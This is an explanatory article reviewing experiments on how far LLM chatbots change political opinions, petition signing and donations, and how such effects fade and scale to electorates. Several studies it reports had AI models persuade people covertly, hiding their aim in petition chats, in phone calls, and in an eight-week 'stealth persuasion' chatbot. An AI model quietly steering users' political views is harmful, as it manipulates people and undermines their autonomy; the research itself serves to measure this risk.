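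Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a misleading way to compare two models when both effects use the same control group, because that group's chance errors don't affect the gap between the models. With the spread assumed earlier, the intervals for the March version of GPT-4o (11.76) and for GPT-4.5 (10.51) would overlap, yet the researchers' direct comparison found a clear difference (p = .004).

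Comparing effects from different studies requires more caution. The same model, the August version of GPT-4o, had an effect of about 9.0 points in Study 1 and 8.6 in Study 3. A gap of this size between two models tested in different papers would therefore not be enough to show that one is more persuasive.

### Is a chatbot more persuasive than an advertisement?

Rand, who worked on both the American election experiment and the 2025 UK study, told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than one would expect from video advertisements. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the US think tank AEI, describes the pro-Harris AI's 3.9-point effect on likely Trump voters as roughly four times the average effect of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

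The advertising figure often comes from a set of 59 experiments from the 2016 campaign. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 presidential advertisements on 34,000 Americans over 29 weeks. Each week they randomly assigned people to watch either one or two campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance, then asked them about the candidates.

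| | Campaign advertisement | Chat with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Car insurance advertisement | AI supporting the other candidate |
| Attitude question | Rating of one candidate, 1 to 5 | Preference between two candidates, 0 to 100 |
| Effect on attitude | 0.049 points | 2.9 points, or about 1.4 per AI |
| Effect on vote choice (percentage points) | 0.7 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |

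The four-fold advantage is hard to find in the answers to the attitude questions. The scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points long, so an effect of 0.049 points is 1.2% of its length, compared with 1.4% for one AI. If ratings of the 2016 candidates had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each effect would be about 0.03 standard deviations. But rating one candidate is a different task from placing oneself between two, so these figures don't establish that the effects were equal.

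Vote choice is a better basis for comparison, because both teams measured it in percentage points. The advertisements were tested against a neutral video, so their effect should be compared with each AI's separate effect. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris chat, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump chat. These increases are two to three times the 0.7-point effect of advertisements. But that estimate has a standard error of 0.7, so the true effect of an advertisement could plausibly be zero or as high as 2.1 points. The data are therefore compatible with a chatbot being several times as persuasive as an advertisement or no more persuasive.

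AEI's multiple is higher partly because it uses the AI's effect on the other side's voters, who moved more than the average participant. Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements had similar effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, so the average advertising effect is a reasonable benchmark for opponents. But the multiple does not apply to the whole electorate.

Comparing the best chats with the average advertisement would be even more lopsided. The largest estimate from the 59 experiments was 0.432 points, according to a later list of corrections, *Errata*. That is almost nine times the average and corresponds to 10.8 points on a 0–100 scale. Coppock and colleagues found little evidence that the advertisements truly differed in effectiveness, so most of that result was probably due to chance. If that estimate had been the only one published, advertisements would have looked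 about as persuasive as the chats in the UK study.

The UK study's 9.4 points is a poor match for the advertising average because the study concerned policies and the advertisements concerned presidential candidates. Most Americans have firm opinions of the candidates by the time of an election, but many people have barely thought about a particular policy. Lin and colleagues found that the gap between the effects of opposing AIs was 2.9 points on the presidential race and 22.7 points on legalising psychedelics, the latter among people with moderate views on the issue. Advertisements about policies would be a fair benchmark for the UK study.

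Both teams asked their questions immediately after the treatment, so neither figure accounts for the effect fading over time. A campaign advertisement usually lasts 30 or 60 seconds, whereas the American chats took about six minutes. But a campaign might show the same person an advertisement many times, while few people would repeat the same conversation, so the effect of one exposure does not show which method would have the larger total effect.

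Participants in both kinds of experiment also paid more attention than people ordinarily would. More than 90% of those shown a campaign advertisement remembered seeing it. At home, many would have looked at their phones or left the room. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment in which advertisements received over 1.1 million impressions. They measured the Democratic vote share in each precinct, so their results include people who ignored the advertisements. The estimated effect was again small. The attention problem is different with a chatbot, because the conversation doesn't happen unless the voter starts typing.

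## Whether the shift lasts and whether it changes behaviour

Most of the effects described so far come from answers that people gave within minutes of a chat. A political campaign is more interested in what those people will think on polling day and what they will do. Researchers survey the same participants again weeks or months later to see whether an effect lasts. To test for changes in behaviour, they give participants a real decision, such as whether to sign a petition or donate money.

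### How a follow-up works

Platforms such as Prolific allow researchers to invite the participants of an earlier study to a new survey. The researchers invite people from every arm, ask the original opinion questions again without another chat, and compare the arms. They still need the control arm, because opinions can drift for reasons that have nothing to do with the experiment. Suppose both arms start at 50:

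| | Just after the chat | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation arm | 60 | 57 |
| Control arm | 50 | 53 |
| Effect | 10 | 4 |

After a month, the conversation arm is 7 points above where it started. But the control arm has risen by 3 points without any persuasion, so only 4 points are due to the chat. The share retained is:

share retained = effect at follow-up / immediate effect = 4/10 = 40%

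The immediate and later effects should be measured in the same people. If the immediate effect was 10 points among all participants but 8 among those who returned, and the later effect was 4 points, dividing 4 by 10 would give 40% and make the effect seem to fade faster than it did. The people who returned kept 4/8, or 50%. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues based the share retained in their 2025 UK study only on people who gave an opinion both times.

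This restriction doesn't help with people who never return, and follow-ups lose far more participants than the original sessions. In the studies below, between 14% and 31% of people were missing at follow-up. If people who regret changing their minds ignore the invitation, for example, the effect would look more durable than it is.

Researchers can again fill in the missing answers with people's starting opinions, which assumes the chat's effect on them has vanished. If 84% of each arm returned and kept 40% of the effect, the estimated share retained would fall to about 34%.

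### Small effects give unreliable shares

The share retained is a ratio, so it becomes very uncertain when the immediate effect is small. Suppose the immediate effect has a standard error of 1 point and the later one 1.5 points, because fewer people took part in the follow-up. If the effect falls from 10 points to 4, the share retained is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10% to 70%. If it falls from 3 points to 1.2, the share is again 40%, but the interval runs from about −60% to 140%.

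The American election experiment by Lin and colleagues gave inconsistent evidence on whether the shift lasts. Immediately after the conversations, the groups that had talked to opposing AIs differed in vote choice by 3.1 percentage points for Harris and 2.2 for Trump. More than a month later, the gap for Harris was almost unchanged at 2.97 points, while the gap for Trump had nearly disappeared, at 0.04. Each of the later figures has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it is unclear how much of the effect lasted.

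On the 0–100 preference scale, Lin and colleagues report that slightly more than a third of the effect remained. Vargiu and Nai cite this as evidence against the criticism that the initial shifts were volatile and inconsequential. The figure does not come from comparing the two groups at follow-up, as in the example above. It comes from a regression:

change from start to follow-up = a + b × immediate change + c × starting preference + error

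The estimate of b was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44), or 0.25 when the researchers counted the 16% of people who did not return as holding their starting preference. They preferred the regression because it makes better use of a small sample. In 400 simulated scenarios where part of an effect persisted, the regression gave a statistically significant result in 85%, and comparing the groups at follow-up did so in 41%.

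However, the regression compares people whose answers changed a lot with people whose answers changed little, and the size of the change was not randomly assigned. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is correlational but consider confounding very unlikely, because only minutes separated the first two answers.

Random error in the answers is a more serious problem. In the simulations, the first two answers differ only because of the treatment, whereas real answers also vary by chance. Suppose nobody's true preference changed. Someone who answers 40 and then 44 probably has a true preference near 42, so the best prediction for the follow-up is about 42. In the regression, this would look like half of the 4-point change persisting. If every pair of the three answers has correlation r, the regression gives b = r/(1 + r), which is 0.44 for r = 0.8 and 0.49 for r = 0.95. A value of 0.34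 could therefore appear without any lasting persuasion.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. By that method, 26% of the original gap remained, or about 0.8 of the 2.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. "About a third" accurately reports the published estimate, but the experiment provides little evidence either way on whether the effect lasted.

### How much remained after different delays

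The most durable effect comes from an earlier study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and then had a three-round chat with GPT-4 Turbo, which either argued against the theory or discussed a neutral topic. In the first of two experiments, arguing against the theory reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral chat did (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7).

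Costello and colleagues surveyed participants again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the chat. When they assumed that the 14% who did not return had gone back to their starting beliefs, the effect was still 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9). If the effect had not faded at all among the rest, this estimate would have been about 14.4 points, so any fading was probably slight.

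These figures predate a correction. In 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice from the journal's publisher, Phelan describes inconsistent use of the screening criteria and problems with the public dataset that made some values hard to reproduce. The researchers say their findings hold up in a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

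The study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has included corrected data since September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the original abstract. The archive still reports a reduction in belief of about 20% that remained two months later, but the exact figures above may have changed.

Effects on political opinions faded much more:

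| Persuader and topic | Delay | Immediate effect (scale points) | Effect at follow-up (scale points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo against conspiracy theories | 2 months | 16.8 | No significant decline | Nearly all |
| GPT-4o on UK policies | 1 month | About 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Opposing AIs on the US election | Over 1 month | 2.9 (gap) | About 0.8 (not significant) | 26% |
| LLMs on UK policies, 2026 experiments | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
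| Humans on UK policies, 2026 experiments | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 (not significant) | 5% |

In the 2025 UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of GPT-4o's effect in the first conversation lasted, compared with 42% in the second, which drew on the longer list of issues. The similar results make it less likely that the share that lasts depends on the ten original issues, though many of the same people contributed to both results.

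If effects kept fading at that monthly rate, only about 1% would remain after five months. The 14% in the 2026 experiments therefore suggests that an effect fades quickly at first and more slowly later. But those experiments used newer models and different issues, so their effects may have faded at a different rate. Researchers could measure how effects fade directly by randomly assigning participants to a follow-up after a week, a month or six months.

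It is unclear why the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted so much longer. People often hear arguments about tax and immigration, which may move their opinions back, but they may rarely hear anyone defend a particular conspiracy theory. Specific counterevidence may also be harder to forget or dismiss than a general case for a policy. No study has randomised these features. Lin and colleagues asked how closely people had followed election news and whether they remembered anything from the chat, and found no clear evidence that either affected how long the change lasted. These analyses used the same kind of regression as their main estimate, so they are weak evidence too.

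### The follow-up of the 2026 experiments

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone who took part in their comparison of LLMs with human experts to take a new survey. Of the 4,055 persuadees in the three opinion experiments, 2,782 (69%) gave their opinions again, a median of 10 months after the first two experiments and 5 months after the third. The LLMs' remaining effect of 1.9 points is therefore an average over different delays.

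The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but they reused the preregistered statistical models with the new answers in place of the old ones.

At follow-up, the 95% confidence interval for the LLMs' effect was 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the interval for the human persuaders' effect was −1.1 to 1.9. When the two were compared directly, the LLMs still had an advantage of 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). Similar proportions of people returned after talking with LLMs and with humans, and the advantage held when the researchers reweighted the sample and allowed for different kinds of people dropping out.

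LLMs had a larger immediate effect than humans and still had a larger effect at follow-up, but the data are too imprecise to show whose persuasion faded faster in proportion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasion by LLMs might have faded faster, because their long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of counterarguments. They conclude that it did not, since LLMs retained at least as large a share of their effect as humans did. However, dividing the ends of each follow-up interval by the immediate effect gives shares from 3% to 26% for LLMs and from −15% to 26% for humans.

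### Signing real petitions

A lasting change of opinion may not lead to action. In two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults to test whether LLMs could get people to act. The software assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. About a fifth of participants had a neutral chat about a topic such as recycling or antibiotics. The others talked for about seven minutes with an LLM that the researchers had told to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim.

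Everyone could then sign the petition on a separate website, where they also had to agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

Chatting with a persuasive LLM increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also led participants to donate an extra 4.9% of their study bonus to the organisation, or about 8 pence. In another task, participants could raise 3 pence for the organisation with each click, up to 100 clicks. The persuasive LLMs increased this by only 2.3 clicks on average, and the difference was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. LLMs may be less effective when helping takes tedious work, but one task isn't enough to establish this.

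The effect rose from 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment to 19.7 in the second, but the second also used newer models and some different petitions, so the increase does not measure how much better its persuasion strategies were. Both experiments included a prompt to give facts about the issue, and the effect of that prompt rose from about 12 to 16 percentage points. Unless that rise was due to chance, something other than the new strategies must explain part of the overall increase.

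As in the opinion experiments, comparing with a neutral chat leaves in the estimate any effect of simply spending several minutes on the subject.

### Do the conditions that change opinions also produce signatures?

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants, before and after the chat, how much they supported the petition. They then checked whether the conditions that increased support most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the second experiment's eight persuasion strategies.

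A correlation based on so few conditions is very imprecise. If each condition counts as one independent observation, the 95% confidence intervals are:

| | Conditions | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Second experiment | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both combined | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

The results rule out a near-perfect correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, but not a moderate one. Chance errors in the estimates of the individual effects also push the correlation towards zero. In the second experiment, the strategies' effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, and the researchers' test for differences between them implies that about a third of the variation was due to chance.

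The correlations also compare conditions, such as different models or prompts, rather than individual people. A correlation of zero would mean that knowing which model or prompt changed opinions most would not help predict which one produced the most signatures. People who had changed their minds could still be much more likely to sign than people who hadn't.

The results for individual prompts are better evidence that the two outcomes differ. In the second experiment, the prompt telling the LLM to give facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support but the worst of the eight at producing signatures. The prompt most effective at producing signatures let the LLM combine all the other strategies, and the second most effective had people plan when and how they would act.

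The researchers also asked participants how much they had learned. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the average answer correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support but at −0.15 with the effect on signing. The correlation of 0.87 shows that 15 conditions are enough to reveal a very strong relationship, and that the estimated effects on support are not mostly noise. The second experiment gave almost the same correlations, 0.85 and −0.16.

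One explanation is that the messages change some people's attitudes and other people's behaviour. In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on support were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and the effects on behaviour among those who did. A supporter may need only a reminder or some encouragement to sign, while an opponent can become much less hostile and still refuse. Their checks suggest that this pattern does not arise merely because supporters were already near the top of the support scale.

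The American election experiment shows a similar split. According to Lin and colleagues, the AIs changed candidate preferences mostly among the other side's supporters, but increased the stated likelihood of voting mostly among their own candidate's supporters. The pro-Harris AI raised that likelihood by 2.4 points among Harris supporters and had no detectable effect among Trump supporters. These answers are weaker evidence about behaviour than a signature, because people can easily say they will vote and then not do it.

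The petition experiments may also exaggerate the gap between opinions and behaviour, because the researchers told the LLMs to obtain signatures. An LLM can do that by getting sympathetic people to sign, without changing opponents' views of the policy. The effects on opinions and behaviour might correspond more closely if the LLMs were told to change opinions, as in the UK policy experiments. Until someone tests this, a model's lead in scale points is a poor predictor of how many people it would get to act.

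### Donations to Save the Children

In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared an LLM with 18 professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain what individual donations achieve. After the conversation, 2,888 participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

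| | Increase in donations compared with a neutral chat (pence) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| LLM's advantage | 14.7 | 11.3 to 18.1 |

The LLM persuaded 6.0 percentage points more people to donate than the canvassers did, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. Donors who talked with the LLM gave 12.9 pence more on average than those who talked with a canvasser.

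Hackenburg and colleagues describe the LLM as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. As with opinions, this ratio is less certain than the difference between the two, because it depends on the control group, which had only 341 people. If that group's average donation had been 2 pence lower or higher, the ratio would have been 2.7 or 4.2.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the persuadees another £1 bonus and the same choice, this time without a conversation. Neither the LLM nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donation. The difference between them was 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0), so the LLM's original advantage of 14.7 pence had almost certainly shrunk by more than half and may have disappeared.

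The second decision may understate how persuaded people remained by the charity's case, because some who gave the first time may have felt that they had already done their part. The first donation still stands after the effect fades, as does a signature on a petition, so even an effect that lasts only a few minutes can matter if people can act on it immediately. If the action is a vote several months away, much more depends on how much of the effect remains.

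## From paid participants to ordinary chatbot use

In a survey experiment, nearly everyone assigned to a persuasive chat completes it, because the researchers pay them. A voter at home has to come across the chatbot, decide to reply, and keep reading long enough to reach an argument. The next day, the voter may hear the opposite case from a friend, a newspaper or another chatbot. An effect of 10 points among paid participants does not account for these differences.

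### From one conversation to a whole population

The average effect of a campaign on a population is roughly the product of four numbers:

population effect = reach × engagement × effect per conversation × share retained

- *Reach* is the share of the population who get the chance to talk with the persuader.
- *Engagement* is the share of those people who have a conversation.
- *Effect per conversation* is the average shift, in scale points, among people who talk.
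- *Share retained* is the fraction of that shift left on polling day.

Suppose a campaign invites 20% of voters to chat with an LLM and one in ten accepts, so that the LLM talks with 2% of all voters. Each of them moves by 10 points, and 40% of the shift remains on polling day, about the share that Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month in the 2025 UK study. The result is:

0.20 × 0.10 × 10 × 0.40 = 0.08 points

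Average opinion in the electorate moves by less than a hundredth of the survey effect. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, at most about 0.11% of voters would change sides, or about 11,000 people in an electorate of 10 million. That could decide only a very close election.

The third number has to be the average effect among people who would actually talk to the LLM, and a survey may not provide it. Many people who accept a candidate's invitation may already support that candidate, so their support can't rise much. If undecided voters are the most likely to accept, the effect could instead be larger than in the survey.

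The formula also gives everyone who declines an effect of zero. In the example, 18% of voters receive an invitation and ignore it. If the invitation annoyed them enough to move them 0.2 points away from the campaign's position, the average loss across all voters would be 0.036 points, nearly half of the gain. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure and ignores whether people consider political outreach by AI legitimate. They ran an experiment in the United States and the United Kingdom to study how people judge such outreach and the consequences of those judgements.

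Opposing campaigns partly cancel each other out. If a rival's LLM talks with 1.5% of voters and is equally persuasive, the net shift falls from 0.08 points to 0.02. A campaign may also use an LLM in place of another method of persuasion. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that any judgement about the effects of chatbots should begin by asking what would have happened otherwise. He is writing about chatbots that flatter their users, but the point applies to persuasion too. If an LLM replaces professional canvassers, for example, the switch adds only the LLM's advantage over them, about 6 points per conversation.

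### Why exposure may matter more than persuasiveness

Tappin, who co-authored the 2025 UK study, had already criticised the field's focus on persuasiveness in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (December 2025). Most researchers show people a message and measure how much it persuades them. Tappin argues that this is too narrow because the effect of digital content on a population also depends on how many people it reaches.

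Doubling any of the four numbers in the formula doubles the result, so exposure matters more than the others if it varies more between persuaders, and it appears to. In the 2026 experiments, the LLMs were less than three times as persuasive as ordinary crowd-workers, but audiences can differ by a factor of thousands. An LLM that is twice as persuasive as a television advertisement but has a hundredth of its audience would have a fiftieth of the advertisement's total effect.

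In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also accepts that LLMs can persuade people but expects them to have limited influence because it is hard to get anyone's attention.

### What it costs to start a conversation

Survey experiments usually measure only whether people accept a message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, tried to measure the steps before that. They follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two stages, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it.

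Two experiments on Prolific measured acceptance. In the first, 5,198 people either watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue for three minutes that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. The teacher's video and the chat each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and each effect was about 5 points a month later. In the second experiment, which covered three issues, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as a newer Claude model.

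Because the two methods were about equally persuasive, the comparison depended on the cost of reaching people. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of getting Americans to talk with a chatbot, two of them through advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They assumed that each conversation would have the 5-point effect that remained after a month in the survey, so twenty conversations would produce one additional supporter.

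| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues estimated that video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter, which makes chatbots look cheaper. But the ranking depends on how much of an advertisement's effect is assumed to remain outside a survey. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would remain for YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was about 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1% for the advertisements and applied no reduction to the chatbot.

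At their price of $50 per 1,000 views, the experts' answers lead to very different costs:

| Share of the survey effect that an advertisement keeps | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|
| 1% (lowest answer) | $100 |
| 14% (median answer) | $7 |
| 60% (highest answer) | $1.70 |

Advertisements are cheaper than the cheapest chatbot if they keep more than about 2% of the effect measured in surveys. Chen and colleagues describe the calculation as a bounding exercise and acknowledge that they chose a low figure for advertisements and may have overstated the chatbot's effect. The estimate is useful as a limit on how far chatbots might have undercut advertising in 2025, but it is poor evidence that they actually undercut it.

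The estimate of the chatbot's cost may also be too low. The $53 figure is based on all 102 people who wrote at least one statement to the chatbot, but only 73 of them wrote a second. Counting only those 73 raises it to about $73. In the survey experiment, the median participant wrote four messages. The researchers compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people from Meta, so the survey may overstate the effect of the Meta conversations.

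The advertisement that offered $1 also provides a rare measurement of engagement. Of the 8,253 people it reached, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two statements. Multiplying 0.9% by 5 percentage points gives an effect of about 0.04 points per person who saw the advertisement. Chen and colleagues assume an effect of 0.05 points for a YouTube video. Under assumptions that favour the chatbot, the chatbot and the video therefore have nearly the same effect per person reached.

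If 130 million American adults saw the Meta advertisement and responded at the same rate, the chatbot would have about 1.1 million conversations and win about 57,000 votes. The researchers think even these estimates may be too high, because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors. Recruiting through Prolific costs less per conversation, but it had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes.

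LLMs have since become more persuasive. In their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that newer models moved opinions more than campaign advertisements did. A better model raises the effect per conversation but doesn't make more people click on the invitation. If 0.9% of people engaged instead of 9%, the model would have to be ten times as persuasive per conversation to have the same total effect.

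### Campaign texts and phone calls

During the 2026 midterm elections, a growing number of campaigns used LLMs to text voters, sometimes to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (October 2026). These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, so the number of volunteers no longer limits how many voters a campaign can text, but voters still have to answer.

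In one campaign, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). If everyone who replied moved by 10 points and kept 40% of that shift, the average effect among targeted voters would be 0.07 points. If only those who stayed for an hour or more moved this much, the average would be about 0.01 points. The second estimate is probably too low, since a conversation can be persuasive without lasting an hour.

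News reports in December 2026 described a study in which an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans. In May and June 2025, the researchers, led by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University, recruited participants through the survey platform Verasight rather than by cold calling, according to Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. Participants first answered an online survey about government spending on defence and on aid to the poor. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of the two topics and a caller with a male or female voice.

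The calls lasted two to three minutes, according to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век. GPT-4o wrote the caller's side. The caller asked for the participant's view and then argued for the opposite one. The researchers had told participants that they would be interacting with an AI, but the caller didn't introduce itself as one.

Opinions moved towards the caller's position on average, and the gender of the voice made no overall difference. *The Sound of Persuasion* also reports in its summary that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. This pattern comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs further testing.

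The experiment extends the evidence from typed chats to short phone calls, but only among people who had agreed to take part. This let the researchers study the effect of a voice, but not how many voters would answer an unfamiliar number and stay on the line. To measure the effect of cold calls, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters to call, then survey both the voters it called, including those who never picked up, and the voters it didn't call.

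### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues back

A voter may also meet an LLM's arguments without any invitation from a campaign, while using a chatbot for something else. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describes a preregistered field experiment on this possibility. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three arms:

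- *Stealth persuasion.* For eight weeks, participants had a custom-built chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- *Ordinary chatbot.* Participants had an unmodified chatbot.
- *Open persuasion.* Participants had an unmodified chatbot and then a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

| | Stealth persuasion | Open persuasion |
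|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a yes/no question about the policy (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

One open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. If opinions had a standard deviation of 28 scale points, as assumed earlier, the open conversation had an effect of about 10 points and the stealth persuasion about 1 point. The open conversation did about as well as the average persuasive conversation in the 2025 UK study. This suggests that the participants weren't unusually hard to persuade and that the small stealth effect has another cause.

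The stealth effect is too small to measure precisely in an experiment of this size. If the three arms were equally large and people's first and final answers correlated at 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.10 standard deviations. That range includes zero and values nearly three times the estimate, but its upper end is less than a third of the open chat's effect.

The two persuasion arms differed in much more than whether the chatbot hid its aim. Everyone who has an open persuasive chat encounters arguments about the policy. In the stealth arm, only people who bring up the topic do, and many people may use a chatbot for eight weeks without ever mentioning economic policy. The average effect in that arm is:

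effect on the whole arm = share who raised the topic × effect on those people

An average of 0.034 standard deviations is compatible with very different effects on the people who heard the arguments:

| Share of the arm who raised the topic | Effect on each of them (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

In the first row, the chatbot argued with everyone and hardly changed their views. In the last, stealth persuasion was almost as effective as an open chat, but few people encountered it. Both rows give the same small average effect over eight weeks, so the distinction doesn't affect predictions for this chatbot, but it matters a great deal for a chatbot that steers conversations towards politics, or for an issue that people ask about every day.

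Chat logs could separate the two cases. The stealth chatbot behaves differently only after the topic comes up, so the share of people who raise it should be the same in the stealth and ordinary arms, apart from chance. Researchers can therefore compare people who raised it in the stealth arm with people who raised it in the ordinary arm. This keeps the benefit of random assignment, unlike comparing people within the stealth arm who raised the topic with those who didn't.

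Timing may also explain some of the gap. If the researchers asked for opinions immediately after the open chat but at the end of the eight weeks in the stealth arm, some of the stealth effect would already have faded. Suppose that effects fall to 40% of their initial size after a month and keep falling at the same rate, and that the topic is equally likely to come up at any point in the eight weeks. About half of the stealth effect would then remain at the end. Without fading, the stealth effect would have been about 0.07 standard deviations, still a fifth of the open chat's effect.

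An open chat is also devoted to the policy, while an argument slipped into an answer about something else may take up only a sentence or two. A chatbot that has to seem helpful can't keep returning to a subject the user has dropped. Demand effects could also inflate the 0.36 more than the 0.034, because only the open chat reveals its aim. Since the chats differ in several ways, the experiment does not isolate the effect of secrecy. That would require two chats of the same length on the same topic, one with a declared aim and one without.

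Kalla's experiment is closer to ordinary chatbot use than a single survey session is. Chen and colleagues noted in 2025 that they had studied only one conversation per person, and they expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them. Kalla's experiment partly addresses this limitation because it gave participants eight weeks in which they could develop trust, yet the stealth effect was small. However, the participants had agreed to use a researcher's chatbot, and the experiment covered only one economic policy.

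### Do surveys overstate the danger?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into an openly persuasive conversation. The results support this as a criticism of applying survey effects to a whole electorate. They don't suggest the effects are wrong for people who do have such a conversation, since the open chat in the same experiment moved opinions by a similar amount.

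Tadepalli argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world, because study participants volunteer their attention, probably hold their views loosely, and treat the LLM as a trusted source. He also looks for effects in the 2026 midterms, where campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. He would expect Republicans to have beaten their polls if the advertisements had worked, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

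However, an election has no control group, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Most of the money also went to AI-generated videos, which can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can. If AI conversations changed the votes of 0.1% of the electorate, as in the example at the start, nobody could detect it in polls that missed by four points. The midterms give some reason to doubt that AI caused a large swing, but they can't rule out a small one.

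His evidence on foreign influence operations fits the distinction between receiving and accepting a message. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Since these operations failed to find an audience, they provide little evidence about whether their messages would have persuaded people who read them.

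The other reading is that survey experiments measure a capability, and its consequences depend on who can get chatbots in front of people. Chen and colleagues took this view in 2025, concluding that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, but could do so as models improved and exposure became easier. Kalla co-authored that paper and the 2026 benchmark, which describes the newer models' advantage over advertisements as a potential threat to democratic societies. The benchmark is compatible with the field experiment because it measures the effect of a conversation, while the field experiment's result also reflects the chance that no conversation takes place.

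A company that runs a popular chatbot can reach people much more easily than a campaign can, because it already has its users' attention and doesn't need to send invitations. Suppose that half of a country's adults use one chatbot and that it has the stealth effect from Kalla's experiment, about 1 scale point. Average opinion in the country would move by 0.5 points, six times as much as in the campaign example, although the effect per person is a tenth as large. A persuader with a very large audience could therefore still pose a risk even if its effect in an experiment is small. But this calculation assumes that the true stealth effect is as large as the estimate and that nobody notices the chatbot's slant and publicises it.

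The quantities to measure are the same under both readings. No survey could in practice detect their final product, the shift across the electorate, directly, because detecting a shift of 0.08 points would take about 790,000 people per arm by the formula used earlier. Researchers could instead randomise the invitations and survey only the people eligible for one. In the campaign example, one in ten of those invited talks with the LLM and keeps a shift of 4 points, so the average effect among everyone invited is 0.4 points. Detecting that would take about 32,000 people per arm.

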